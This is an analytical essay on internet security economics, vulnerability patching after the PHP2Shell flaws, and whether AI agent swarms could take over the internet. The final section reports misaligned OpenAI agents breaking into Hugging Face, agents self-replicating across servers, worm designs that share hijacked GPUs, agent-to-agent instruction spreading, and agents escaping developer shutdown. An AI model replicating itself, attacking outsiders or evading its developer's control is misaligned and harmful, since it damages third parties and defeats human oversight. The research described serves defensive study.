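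| DNSSEC | Owners of names and operators of resolvers | Users, though neither they nor their software usually notice | Only if the name is signed and the resolver checks | Nobody for the whole system; registries can offer discounts |
| HTTPS | The website | The website and its visitors | Yes, from the first site | Browser makers |

A shop that installs an HTTPS certificate protects its own customers the same day, whatever other shops do. The costs of DNSSEC fall on several organisations that gain little from it, and Huston adds that applications usually can't tell whether anyone has checked a signature. They have to verify the server themselves anyway, and HTTPS already does this. If a false DNS answer sends a bank's customer to an impostor's server, the impostor can't present a valid certificate for the bank, so the browser will show a warning. The success of HTTPS therefore removed much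 of the reason to install DNSSEC, but not all of it. Certificate authorities rely on name lookups when they check who controls a domain, so an attacker who can falsify those lookups may obtain a real certificate.

### Countries and networks that don't fit

Some facts fit this pattern badly. Filtering spoofed traffic has the worst incentives of the four fixes, yet about three-quarters of the networks that CAIDA tested do it. Lone and colleagues call it remarkable that so many comply, though they found at least some unfiltered addresses at 250 of the 334 internet providers they studied. Even partial filtering needs explaining if it brings no profit. Neither a provider's revenue nor its prices made a significant difference, but providers that had signed their addresses under RPKI tended to filter more. Professional pride and competent staff, which the table leaves out, seem to matter too.

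Adoption rates can be misleading. Signing 7% of names gives at least those names some protection, but when 74% of networks filter, an attacker can still send packets from any of the other 26%, and the victim can't tell which of those networks they came from.

DNSSEC adoption varies widely between top-level domains. In the Netherlands, about 60% of names had signatures in early 2023, according to CircleID (2023), and the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains were above 50%. The share in .com was under 5% with the same technology, so bad design can't fully explain the low adoption there. The Dutch registry had offered financial incentives, which changes who pays. That supports the economic explanation, but it also shows that one organisation's decision can change the answers in the table. Internet Society's *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* notes that incentives and free software have not been enough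 globally, and suggests that the design may also be at fault.

Four cases can't prove much, particularly when their outcomes were known before anyone drew up the table. HTTPS did well on every question, so we can't tell from its success which answer mattered most. Chrome's 2018 label came too late to explain how HTTPS passed the halfway mark in 2016. Free certificates fit the timing better, but Google had also been ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results since 2014.

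Comparisons within one technology are stronger evidence. Dutch and American domain owners had different incentives to adopt the same technology, DNSSEC. With RPKI, network operators have adopted the half that protects them much faster than the half that puts their own traffic at risk. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that incentives matter, but not that they determine the outcome.

### Four questions for a new scheme

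Anyone who proposes a new security measure for the whole internet should be able to answer the same four questions:

1. Who pays? The cost includes the risk of breaking something that works, which has held back DNSSEC and RPKI filtering more than the price of equipment.
2. Who gains? If the benefit goes mainly to strangers, most operators will need a reason other than profit.
3. Does it help before everyone has joined? A scheme that protects its first user can grow by itself. One that an attacker can avoid by moving to another network has to reach almost everyone.
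4. Who could compel the rest? Goodwill runs out well before the last quarter of networks, as the record on spoofing suggests.

A good answer to the fourth question can make up for bad answers to the others, but it makes the internet somewhat less open. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting one widely used type of certificate authority key from 15 March 2027. Sites that depend on such a key must get a new certificate by then, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. The change is meant to keep users safe. Anyone can still put up a website without asking permission, but a handful of browser makers decide whether visitors will see it without a warning.

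## Can software be repaired faster than agents find its flaws?

Browser makers pushed the web towards encryption by putting warnings in front of sites that lacked it. Repairing the software on endpoints could make the internet safer without giving anyone that kind of power. The strongest case for keeping the network open is that contact from strangers is harmless if endpoints are sound. A packet can't take over a server whose software handles it correctly, so the owner wouldn't need to know whether it came from a customer, a criminal or a stray agent, and nobody would have to give up reachability or anonymity.

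Attackers can do some harm without a software flaw, since a botnet can flood a secure server and a thief can log in to it with a stolen password. But a single flaw in popular software can let strangers into millions of machines, so the internet's security depends heavily on whether defenders can repair such flaws before attackers use them.

### Four intervals

The life of a vulnerability has four intervals:

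1. **Discovery** lasts from the day a programmer introduces the flaw until somebody finds it.
2. **Disclosure** lasts from then until the people who maintain the software know about it.
3. **Patch release** lasts until they publish a fix.
4. **Installation** lasts until the owner of a particular machine applies the fix.

If an attacker gets a working exploit at time *E* and the owner installs the patch at time *I*, the owner is exposed for *I* − *E*, or not at all if *I* comes first. A flaw can remain in the code for twenty years without hurting anyone if every owner installs the patch before any attacker has an exploit.

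Software is rarely repaired faster than agents find its flaws, partly because patches help attackers too. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see roughly where the flaw was. Agents are good at this, so publishing a patch can start the most dangerous period for owners who haven't installed it.

Suppose an owner takes 30 days to install each patch and attackers need 14 days to turn a patch into an exploit (all numbers here are invented). The owner is exposed for 16 days per patch, so two serious patches a year mean 32 days of exposure. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and raises the number of serious patches to one a month. The same owner is then exposed for 29 days per patch, or 348 days a year, while an owner whose machine updates itself overnight isn't exposed at all. Finding more flaws therefore makes owners who patch quickly safer, but it can make those who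 patch slowly much less safe.

### PHP2Shell

The clearest test so far came in October 2026, when programmers repaired two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that builds web pages on the server. By common estimates, about 70% of websites use it. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. They were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own programmers had made no mistakes.

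A researcher at Calif, a security firm, found one of the flaws in August with the help of an OpenAI model, according to *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026). The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the work was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to help open-source projects with their bugs. Moon (2026) reported the initiative's launch in June in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Wiz, another security company, found both flaws independently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI then spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers, who wrote the fixes, and with companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared protections in advance.

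Accounts differ on how old the flaws are. Jacobson writes that the vulnerability had been in PHP's code for over a decade. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Both could be right if developers had known about a bug for two years without realising how dangerous it was.

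The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked before the planned release, so PHP brought its patches forward to 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches came out.

Some sites had protection before a patch existed. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes a filter rule, often called a virtual patch, that blocks requests resembling the attack. CrowdSec, which makes the filter, had the rule running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix, and it blocked the first attempt 24 minutes later. Cloudflare can protect many sites at once this way, but only those that already route their traffic through its network.

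The US National Security Agency, the FBI, Japan's prime minister and the EU's computer emergency response team urged organisations to update. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that 22.6 million instances were potentially vulnerable (cited in Forlini, 2026, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*). Government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. The game store GOG and many smaller sites also went offline while their operators rushed to patch them.

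The owners had chosen those outages themselves, and there was little evidence of actual break-ins. One startup owner said hackers had stolen source code and leaked legal documents. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then retracted the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation as of 26 October, apparently not counting the startup's claim.

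There were many attempts. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and 171 of those addresses were sending code, not just probing. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, saw attackers gain control of decoy servers 35 times, but he had set those servers up to make the attack easy. CrowdSec counted 1,187 addresses by the end of the first Sunday, with about 130 new ones a day, a rate that was not rising.

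Owners seem to have been lucky that these flaws were so hard to exploit. In the second week, the security specialist Adrian Sanabria judged that none of the public exploits worked. Calif and Trail of Bits, another security company, had working exploits but kept them private. The head of Trail of Bits said his worked reliably against ordinary server configurations, so a criminal with similar skill could presumably build one too.

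PHP's own repairs were also incomplete. Another flaw became public two days after the October patches, and PHP apparently decided against an emergency fix, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*. The flaw was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026), so owners had no official patch to install for those four weeks. Later that day PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Owners who had updated in October had to update again.

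In this case, finding the flaw took years, and disclosing it and releasing a patch took about two months in total. Well-run sites installed the patch in a few hours, but many other sites will never install it.

### What defenders have gained

AI has helped most with finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It offered the model to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable model. At the time, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

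The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best restricted models by some months. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards and connect it to attack tools such as ARTEX. A few months is enough time to patch a browser that updates itself, but it may not be enough for a hospital scanner, which can stay in use for fifteen years.

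AI can also write patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. In one run, the system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. The computing cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. All of these flaws let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, so an outsider would first need another way to get that access. The cost excludes the time kernel maintainers need to check the patches, though OpenAI reports that they are moving quickly.

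Attackers can pay a similar price to find flaws, and a criminal may need only one. But a flaw that defenders have found and fixed everywhere is worthless to attackers who find it later. Wiz independently found the flaw that Calif had reported, which suggests that people searching with good models often find the same flaws. Defenders who search first could therefore fix many of the flaws attackers would find, but if they delay, attackers could exploit those flaws before they are fixed.

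Another approach is to write software in languages that prevent certain mistakes. PHP2Shell involved corrupted memory, as did the buffer overflows behind several early worms. Languages such as C, which PHP is written in, let a program write to the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google began writing new parts of Android in such languages, and reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Most of the old code was not rewritten, but the share still fell because programmers kept finding and fixing old flaws while adding far fewer new ones.

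### What a proof guarantees

The most ambitious remedy is to prove that software lacks a whole class of flaws. Testing can't prove this, because even a 100-byte input has 256<sup>100</sup> possible values, a 241-digit number that is far too many to try.

A proof starts with an exact statement, for example that no input up to a certain length can make a program read or write outside its own memory. The author, who may be a person or an AI model, derives the statement from the program's code in small logical steps. A separate program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Users therefore need to trust only the checker, which can be small and well studied, and not the author.

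Formal verification used to be too expensive for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Many programs reuse the code in a library, so one proof can benefit a lot of them.

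These proofs are much narrower than a certificate that the software is safe. Some show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover longer inputs, other chips, or programs whose threads share memory.

A proof can also cover the wrong property. A login library could be proved never to corrupt memory and still let anyone log in with an empty password. To rule out such flaws by proof, somebody has to write down what the software is supposed to do, and nobody has ever done this completely for a large website. A proof also depends on assumptions about anything it doesn't cover, such as the chip the software runs on.

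Still, some of the properties that are easiest to state are among those attackers violate most often. A proof that code has no memory errors would rule out the kind of flaw behind PHP2Shell without anyone having to find the specific mistake. The 123 libraries are a tiny share of the code on the internet, but adding to them costs much less than it used to.

### The patch that nobody installs

None of this helps a machine that stays on old software. PHP's maintainers no longer support version 8.1 or anything older, and *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that these versions got no official fix in October. WordPress, a program for building websites, depends on PHP and powers roughly 40% of all sites. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* looked at some 316,500 WordPress sites that revealed their PHP versions and found that only about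 30% had a current patch. The most common version, on more than 63,000 of those sites (over a fifth), was PHP 7.4, which lost support in November 2022. Some Linux suppliers repair old versions themselves, so version numbers overstate the danger, but it probably still isn't small.

Owners of other software do no better. In March 2026, Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) counted more than 511,000 web servers running Microsoft software that was past its normal support period. More than 227,000 of them were also past Microsoft's period for extended security updates.

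Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw long after it is patched. PHP patched an earlier flaw, which affected servers running Windows, in June 2024, and researchers published exploit code a day later. Seven months after that, attackers were exploiting the flaw more than before. According to Computing's *Global surge in attacks exploiting critical PHP flaw*, one monitoring company detected attempts from 1,089 IP addresses in January 2025 alone and found 79 exploits in circulation.

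Larger organisations with security staff are slow too. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were known to exploit in firewalls, VPN equipment and similar devices. The devices' owners fully repaired only 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

Installing a patch can be a lot of work. Moving a site from PHP 7.4 to a supported version may break parts of it, because newer versions drop old features. Suppose a parent built a primary school's website and has since moved away. There may be nobody left at the school who knows what PHP is. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) quotes a reporter as saying that not everyone who uses PHP knows they do. If the school runs the site on its own computer, the site will probably stay unpatched. If it rents space from a good hosting company, the company may handle the update,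 and one competent host can patch thousands of such sites at once.

Hospitals have more at stake. The WannaCry worm disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, according to the National Audit Office, although a patch was available. Even a hospital with good staff often can't update the computer inside a medical device without the manufacturer's help.

Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage boxes and office equipment. He considers these a low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, so he puts site owners first. That's sensible in the week of an emergency, but these devices may never be patched.

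Fast patching also has limits. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, examined flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to a summary on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page, 23% of those in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they became public, down from 29% in 2025. In those cases, even patching immediately would probably have been too late for some victims. For the other 77%, the first known attack came later, so owners who patched quickly had a chance to protect themselves in time.

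And better code would not have stopped the ConnectWise and FortiGate attackers, who logged in with stolen credentials or reused passwords.

### Who pays for repairs?

PHP is enormously valuable to the companies that use it, but very few people look after its security. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. Someone on the team reads every report, tries to reproduce the problem and checks the report before giving a verdict, and an agent can write reports much faster than the team can do this.

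Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, confirms that AI tools have brought PHP an influx of security reports. Many concern weaknesses that don't count as vulnerabilities but are still worth fixing. PHP's supporters responded by using a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, to hire one more person short-term.

The shortage affected PHP2Shell directly. The PHP Foundation, which pays for part of the work on the language, said that a lack of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) adds that a volunteer prepared installable packages when the leak forced an early release. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security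 Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) tells companies that depend on PHP what the foundation needs from them to keep the work going.

AI companies now cover some of these costs, which is fair, since their products have increased the workload. This funding also gives them influence over who hears about a flaw first. Cloudflare could prepare its defences before 21 October because it was one of the companies that already knew. Telling more companies early would protect more people but make leaks more likely. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for such cases, under which the maintainers decide who learns first. They seem the right people to decide, although a handful of volunteers will find it hard to refuse a company that is paying for their help.

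The European Union has tried to make manufacturers pay. Its Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network. Its duties arrive in stages:

| From | Duty |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. |
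| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must design new products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. |

Updates must install automatically where that suits the product, unless the user opts out. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainers and share any fix it has written. This addresses some of the free riding on projects like PHP. For the most serious breaches, companies face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

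The Act does more to get patches released than to get them installed. It doesn't oblige the school to update its website, because a school that only runs PHP isn't selling a product. Medical devices fall under separate rules. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the duty to provide updates unless someone substantially changes them, so cameras bought this Christmas may still be online in 2036 without the Act ever having required a patch for them. Arakas (2026) found that many systems in use on the internet are already past the end of their support.

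### A couple of bad years?

Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". He said his company already knew of other severe flaws in critical software. TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) presents this as a long disruption that will leave the internet's core software safer. Cloudflare sells protection against attacks that exploit such flaws, but it also sees many of those attacks.

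The numbers support the first half of the forecast. TechSpot cites an estimate from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that nearly a quarter of all vulnerabilities ever recorded were found in 2026, with 3% of the all-time total found in October. That October figure is only slightly above the average of about 2.5% a month over the first ten months of the year. These counts include trivial bugs and disastrous ones equally, and somebody can at least fix a flaw once it has been recorded.

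Whether the bad period ends depends partly on whether defenders can run out of flaws to find. Android's experience suggests that a well-funded team can substantially reduce the number of flaws if it stops adding new ones. But in Linux, OpenAI found that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities, so earlier searches had not come close to finding them all. The seven PHP flaws in November may also be the result of stronger models, or just of more people looking at PHP after October. Agents also write a growing share of new code, some of which will have new flaws.

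It would be a good sign if a strong new model searched a widely used program and found few flaws that its predecessor had missed. Nobody seems to have reported such a result for anything as large as the Linux kernel. Machine-checked proofs can also help, since they can rule out a type of flaw without anyone having to count the flaws that remain.

The evidence about today's internet better supports the view that installing fixes will remain the bottleneck. Code Red's victims were slow to patch in 2001, those in Verizon's sample were slow in 2024, and over a fifth of the WordPress sites Censys examined ran a version of PHP that had lost support years earlier. AI could help with installation too, for example by rewriting a site to work on a newer version of PHP. But someone still has to take responsibility for the problem and have permission to change the machine, and an abandoned device has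 no such person.

Prince is probably right about browsers, phones, large cloud services and other software whose makers can update it themselves. For other software, the same years of finding flaws may make security permanently worse. When programmers fix a flaw in a supported version of PHP, they often reveal one that also exists in versions they no longer support, and an attacker's agent has plenty of time to search the old fixes. Owners of machines running those old versions will have to replace them or block strangers from connecting to them.

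## Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

An unpatched machine endangers other people if an attacker can use it to break into other machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked machines. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more later if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

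Amodei's forecast describes what a swarm could do if it were more capable than the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but similarly misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its operator never intended. He also assumed that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate. He did not predict that such a swarm would appear. His estimate of 6 to 12 months means March to September 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

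The assumption about misalignment has some support. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). At the British institute AISI, agents attacked outsiders in 10 of the 122 test runs. Like the other security tests, though, these cases provide little evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave this way.

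### Warnings and replies

More warnings followed in October, when the PHP flaws became public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Hackening* (2026) that many people at a small conference expected the internet to become "a severely hostile place" within 6 to 12 months. Some worried that people would have to assume an attacker already controlled any internet-connected phone. He advised taking basic precautions and not panicking. *The internet breaks* (Smith, 2026) reports that Jeremie Harris, the founder of Gladstone AI, thought it quite possible that the internet as we know it would disappear for a while.

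Even without a swarm, many separate attackers could make the internet unusable for a while, and so could frightened owners who unplug their machines. Six weeks later, the internet still works. Outages in November affected Microsoft 365, airlines and banks, but officials said that neither criminals nor hostile governments had caused them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*. The likely cause was the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. By some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks have become less common in recent months, though North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October.

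Sean Lawson, a longtime critic of such forecasts, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that cyber policy has repeated the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts describe a catastrophe as inevitable and the press treats their worry as evidence that it is coming. That is a good reason not to treat the number of worried people as evidence. But past false alarms are also weak evidence against a future catastrophe, because those forecasts concerned attackers without agents.

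Several researchers replied to Amodei's forecast in an Associated Press story by Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called a takeover unlikely anytime soon because few places could host the smartest models, which need massive data centres. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself to other systems. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the OpenAI agents had done exactly what their training rewarded, inside a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the security company SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI.

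Misra and Guerrero-Saade explain how the agents got out in July, but their explanation sets no limit on what more capable agents could do once out. If training rewards this behaviour, it is likely to happen again. Thickstun's objection weakens the forecast more, because a botnet controlled by agents can't persist if the agents have no computers that can run them.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, described how AI agents might find somewhere to run. An agent could run on a cloud company's hardware by paying for it or by hiding among the jobs of a customer who doesn't notice. Its developer could then no longer turn it off, and it could go on to hack more machines or obtain money. Nobody has reported an agent completing this whole sequence outside a test, but agents have done parts of it.

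### What taking over would mean

Some 30 billion devices use the internet. The Kimwolf botnet controlled about two million of them, or one in 15,000. A botnet of 300 million devices would be far larger than any on record and would still control only 1%, so a literal takeover of the entire internet would be very difficult.

Serious damage requires much less than taking over the internet. Mirai needed only about 600,000 devices to disrupt popular websites across much of the United States. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1% of all those in use, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. The most expensive worm so far, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, and Amodei's figure is at least ten times that.

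A swarm could reasonably be said to have taken over the internet if it can disrupt most important online services whenever it chooses, and keeps that ability while owners, companies and governments try to remove it. The second condition is much harder to meet. A three-day outbreak could be a disaster, but it would not count as a takeover under this definition.

### How fast a worm grows

The way Code Red spread in 2001 closely followed a simple equation, as Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) found in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*:

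*da/dt* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *t* is time. *K* is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time while almost every target is still uninfected. Growth is proportional to *a* because infected machines do the attacking, and to 1 − *a* because attacks on machines that are already infected achieve nothing. Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/*K*. Growth slows as the worm runs out of targets.

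For a worm that picks addresses at random,

*K* = scan rate × vulnerable machines ÷ possible addresses

Slammer's scan rate depended on each victim's connection. ScienceBlog quotes one of the researchers as saying that a slow connection of one megabit per second allowed 300 copies a second, while a fast university connection allowed 30,000. The average was about 4,000. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and 2<sup>32</sup> addresses,

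*K* = 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.07 per second

This gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds that Moore and colleagues measured. The difference is probably because there were more than 75,000 machines. Moore and colleagues described that figure as a minimum when they announced their results, and about 88,000 machines would give 8.5 seconds.

Staniford and colleagues assumed for simplicity that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. If owners clean infected machines at a rate *r*, the equation becomes

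*da/dt* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*) − *r* × *a*

The worm initially grows at the rate *K* − *r*. If *r* is larger than *K*, the outbreak dies out. If *K* is larger and cleaned machines can catch the worm again, the infected share settles at 1 − *r*/*K*. To stop Slammer by cleaning alone, owners would have had to clean the average machine within 14 seconds of its infection. Restarting a computer removed Slammer, which existed only in memory, but the computer could catch it again minutes later.

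Patching is more effective because it also reduces *K*. Code Red's *K* was 1.8 per hour in July 2001 and 0.7 when the worm became active again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. Direct tests at the time found the patch on only about a third, so some owners may have switched their servers off instead. Code Red still spread in August despite these measures.

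### What agents change in the equation

| | Slammer | Agents in laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 4,000 attempts a second | 30 to 60 minutes to make one copy |
| Ways in | One flaw | Many flaws, bad settings and stolen passwords |
| What the victim's machine needs | One database program | A powerful graphics processor (GPU), or a link to another machine that has one |

The first and third rows reduce *K*, while the second raises it by adding to the number of vulnerable machines.

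*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent could break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on one data-centre GPU, succeeded in 33% of its attempts. Such a GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both Claude models copied a Qwen model rather than themselves, because their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) stay on company servers.

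These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures would reduce Qwen's 33% to 27%, but someone who wants to release a worm can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

In a further test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to another in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

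Suppose, as a rough calculation, that each attempt takes an hour and a third succeed. *K* is then about 0.33 per hour, so the number of copies doubles about every two hours. This is about 750 times slower than Slammer, but it would still produce a million copies in less than two days if the worm never ran out of equally easy targets.

A swarm would very quickly run out of servers it could use. Each server in the test had one simple flaw, no defences, and a stored password that gave control of the whole machine. The agent also knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be a shortage of servers that have suitable GPUs and that an agent can both reach and break into.

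The equation shows roughly how severe the shortage would have to be to stop the worm from growing. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for an organisation to detect an intrusion. If that is taken as the average time to remove a copy, *r* is 0.1 per day. *K* with perfect targets is about 8 per day, so the worm grows only if more than one attempt in 80 is aimed at a machine as weak as those in the test. The worm could raise that share by scanning for promising machines first, while faster detection would raise the share it needs. Neither number is known for the real internet, which is a large part of why experts disagree.

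### Where would the agents run?

The largest models won't fit on ordinary hijacked machines, as Thickstun says, but a worm doesn't need a model on every machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one in which infected machines without a suitable GPU send their queries to infected machines that have one. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, and after seven days it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines.

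In those runs, the model ran on GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing the model on a victim's own GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. When Thickstun asked for evidence of self-replication in September, two groups had already published some, although for much smaller models than the ones he was discussing.

Relying on shared GPUs slows a worm down, because each GPU can run the AI model for only a limited number of infected machines. This may be why the number of infected machines in the experiment at first grew steadily instead of doubling.

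Guan and colleagues note that suitable types of GPU have shipped in the millions, but most are in data centres that don't accept uninvited connections, and owners of such expensive hardware tend to notice when someone else is using it. Other machines are easier targets. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 machines on which strangers could use an AI model without logging in, though many of these ran small models. The best home graphics cards are also becoming able to run the models used in the replication tests.

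Alternatively, the agents could stay on their developer's computers and use hijacked machines only to relay attacks, as OpenAI's agents largely did in July. The swarm could then use the strongest models available. For now, it would also be the easiest kind of swarm to stop, because the developer could switch it off unless it stole its own weights and found a data centre to run them in.

### Does variety protect the internet?

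Variety in software kept most machines safe from Slammer, but it gives less protection against an agent. Guan and colleagues built a network with many versions of Linux and Windows and some simulated household devices. The worm correctly identified about 80% of the known flaws and 83% of the more general weaknesses, such as default passwords. On three machines with flaws published after the model's training ended, it read public advisories and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

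Variety did slow the worm. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and it did worse against Windows and web applications. It failed mostly because it made mistakes in its code, and better models will make fewer of them.

A more serious limitation is that every machine in the network had at least one exploitable flaw, and none had antivirus or other active defences. An outside appraisal, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), notes that patching, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into separate parts still block this worm. The specialists in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) likewise expect established security measures to control most of the danger. That is probably true for organisations that use them, but many don't. Even so, a worm that can reach only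 neglected machines is a smaller problem than one that can take over the internet.

Shared services can cancel out the benefit of variety. Franzen reports that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a site from which programmers download ready-made code, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. A malicious package can affect every machine that installs it, whatever other software the machine runs.

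Agents that read one another's messages also give attackers a new way in. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies an epidemic model to malicious instructions that spread between AI agents, each in contact with five others. Even against the most resistant AI model tested, 40% of attacks succeeded. If owners cleared 5% of infections in each round of messages, about 95% of agents would end up infected. Real agents are less evenly connected, and an infected agent can do only what its owner's permissions allow, so infecting 95% of agents would not give an attacker control of 95% of machines.

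### Getting rid of it

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, shows how hard a worm can be to remove. Infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new domain names every day. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that run domain names formed a working group, which worked out the names in advance and registered them first. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains. The group persuaded registries around the world to block those too. The creators still sent spam software to some machines through direct connections between infected computers, but they lost most of their control over the botnet.

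Cleaning the computers went much worse. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million were still infected six years later. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference, and the infections were disappearing more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP. If infections peaked at around six million computers (estimates vary widely), an infected computer had roughly a one in four chance of being clean a year later.

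Police have since found a faster method for some botnets. In January 2021, authorities in several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet and used them to send infected machines a program that removed the malware. Emotet was back by November. In August 2023, the FBI used a similar method against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, but new Qakbot activity appeared within months.

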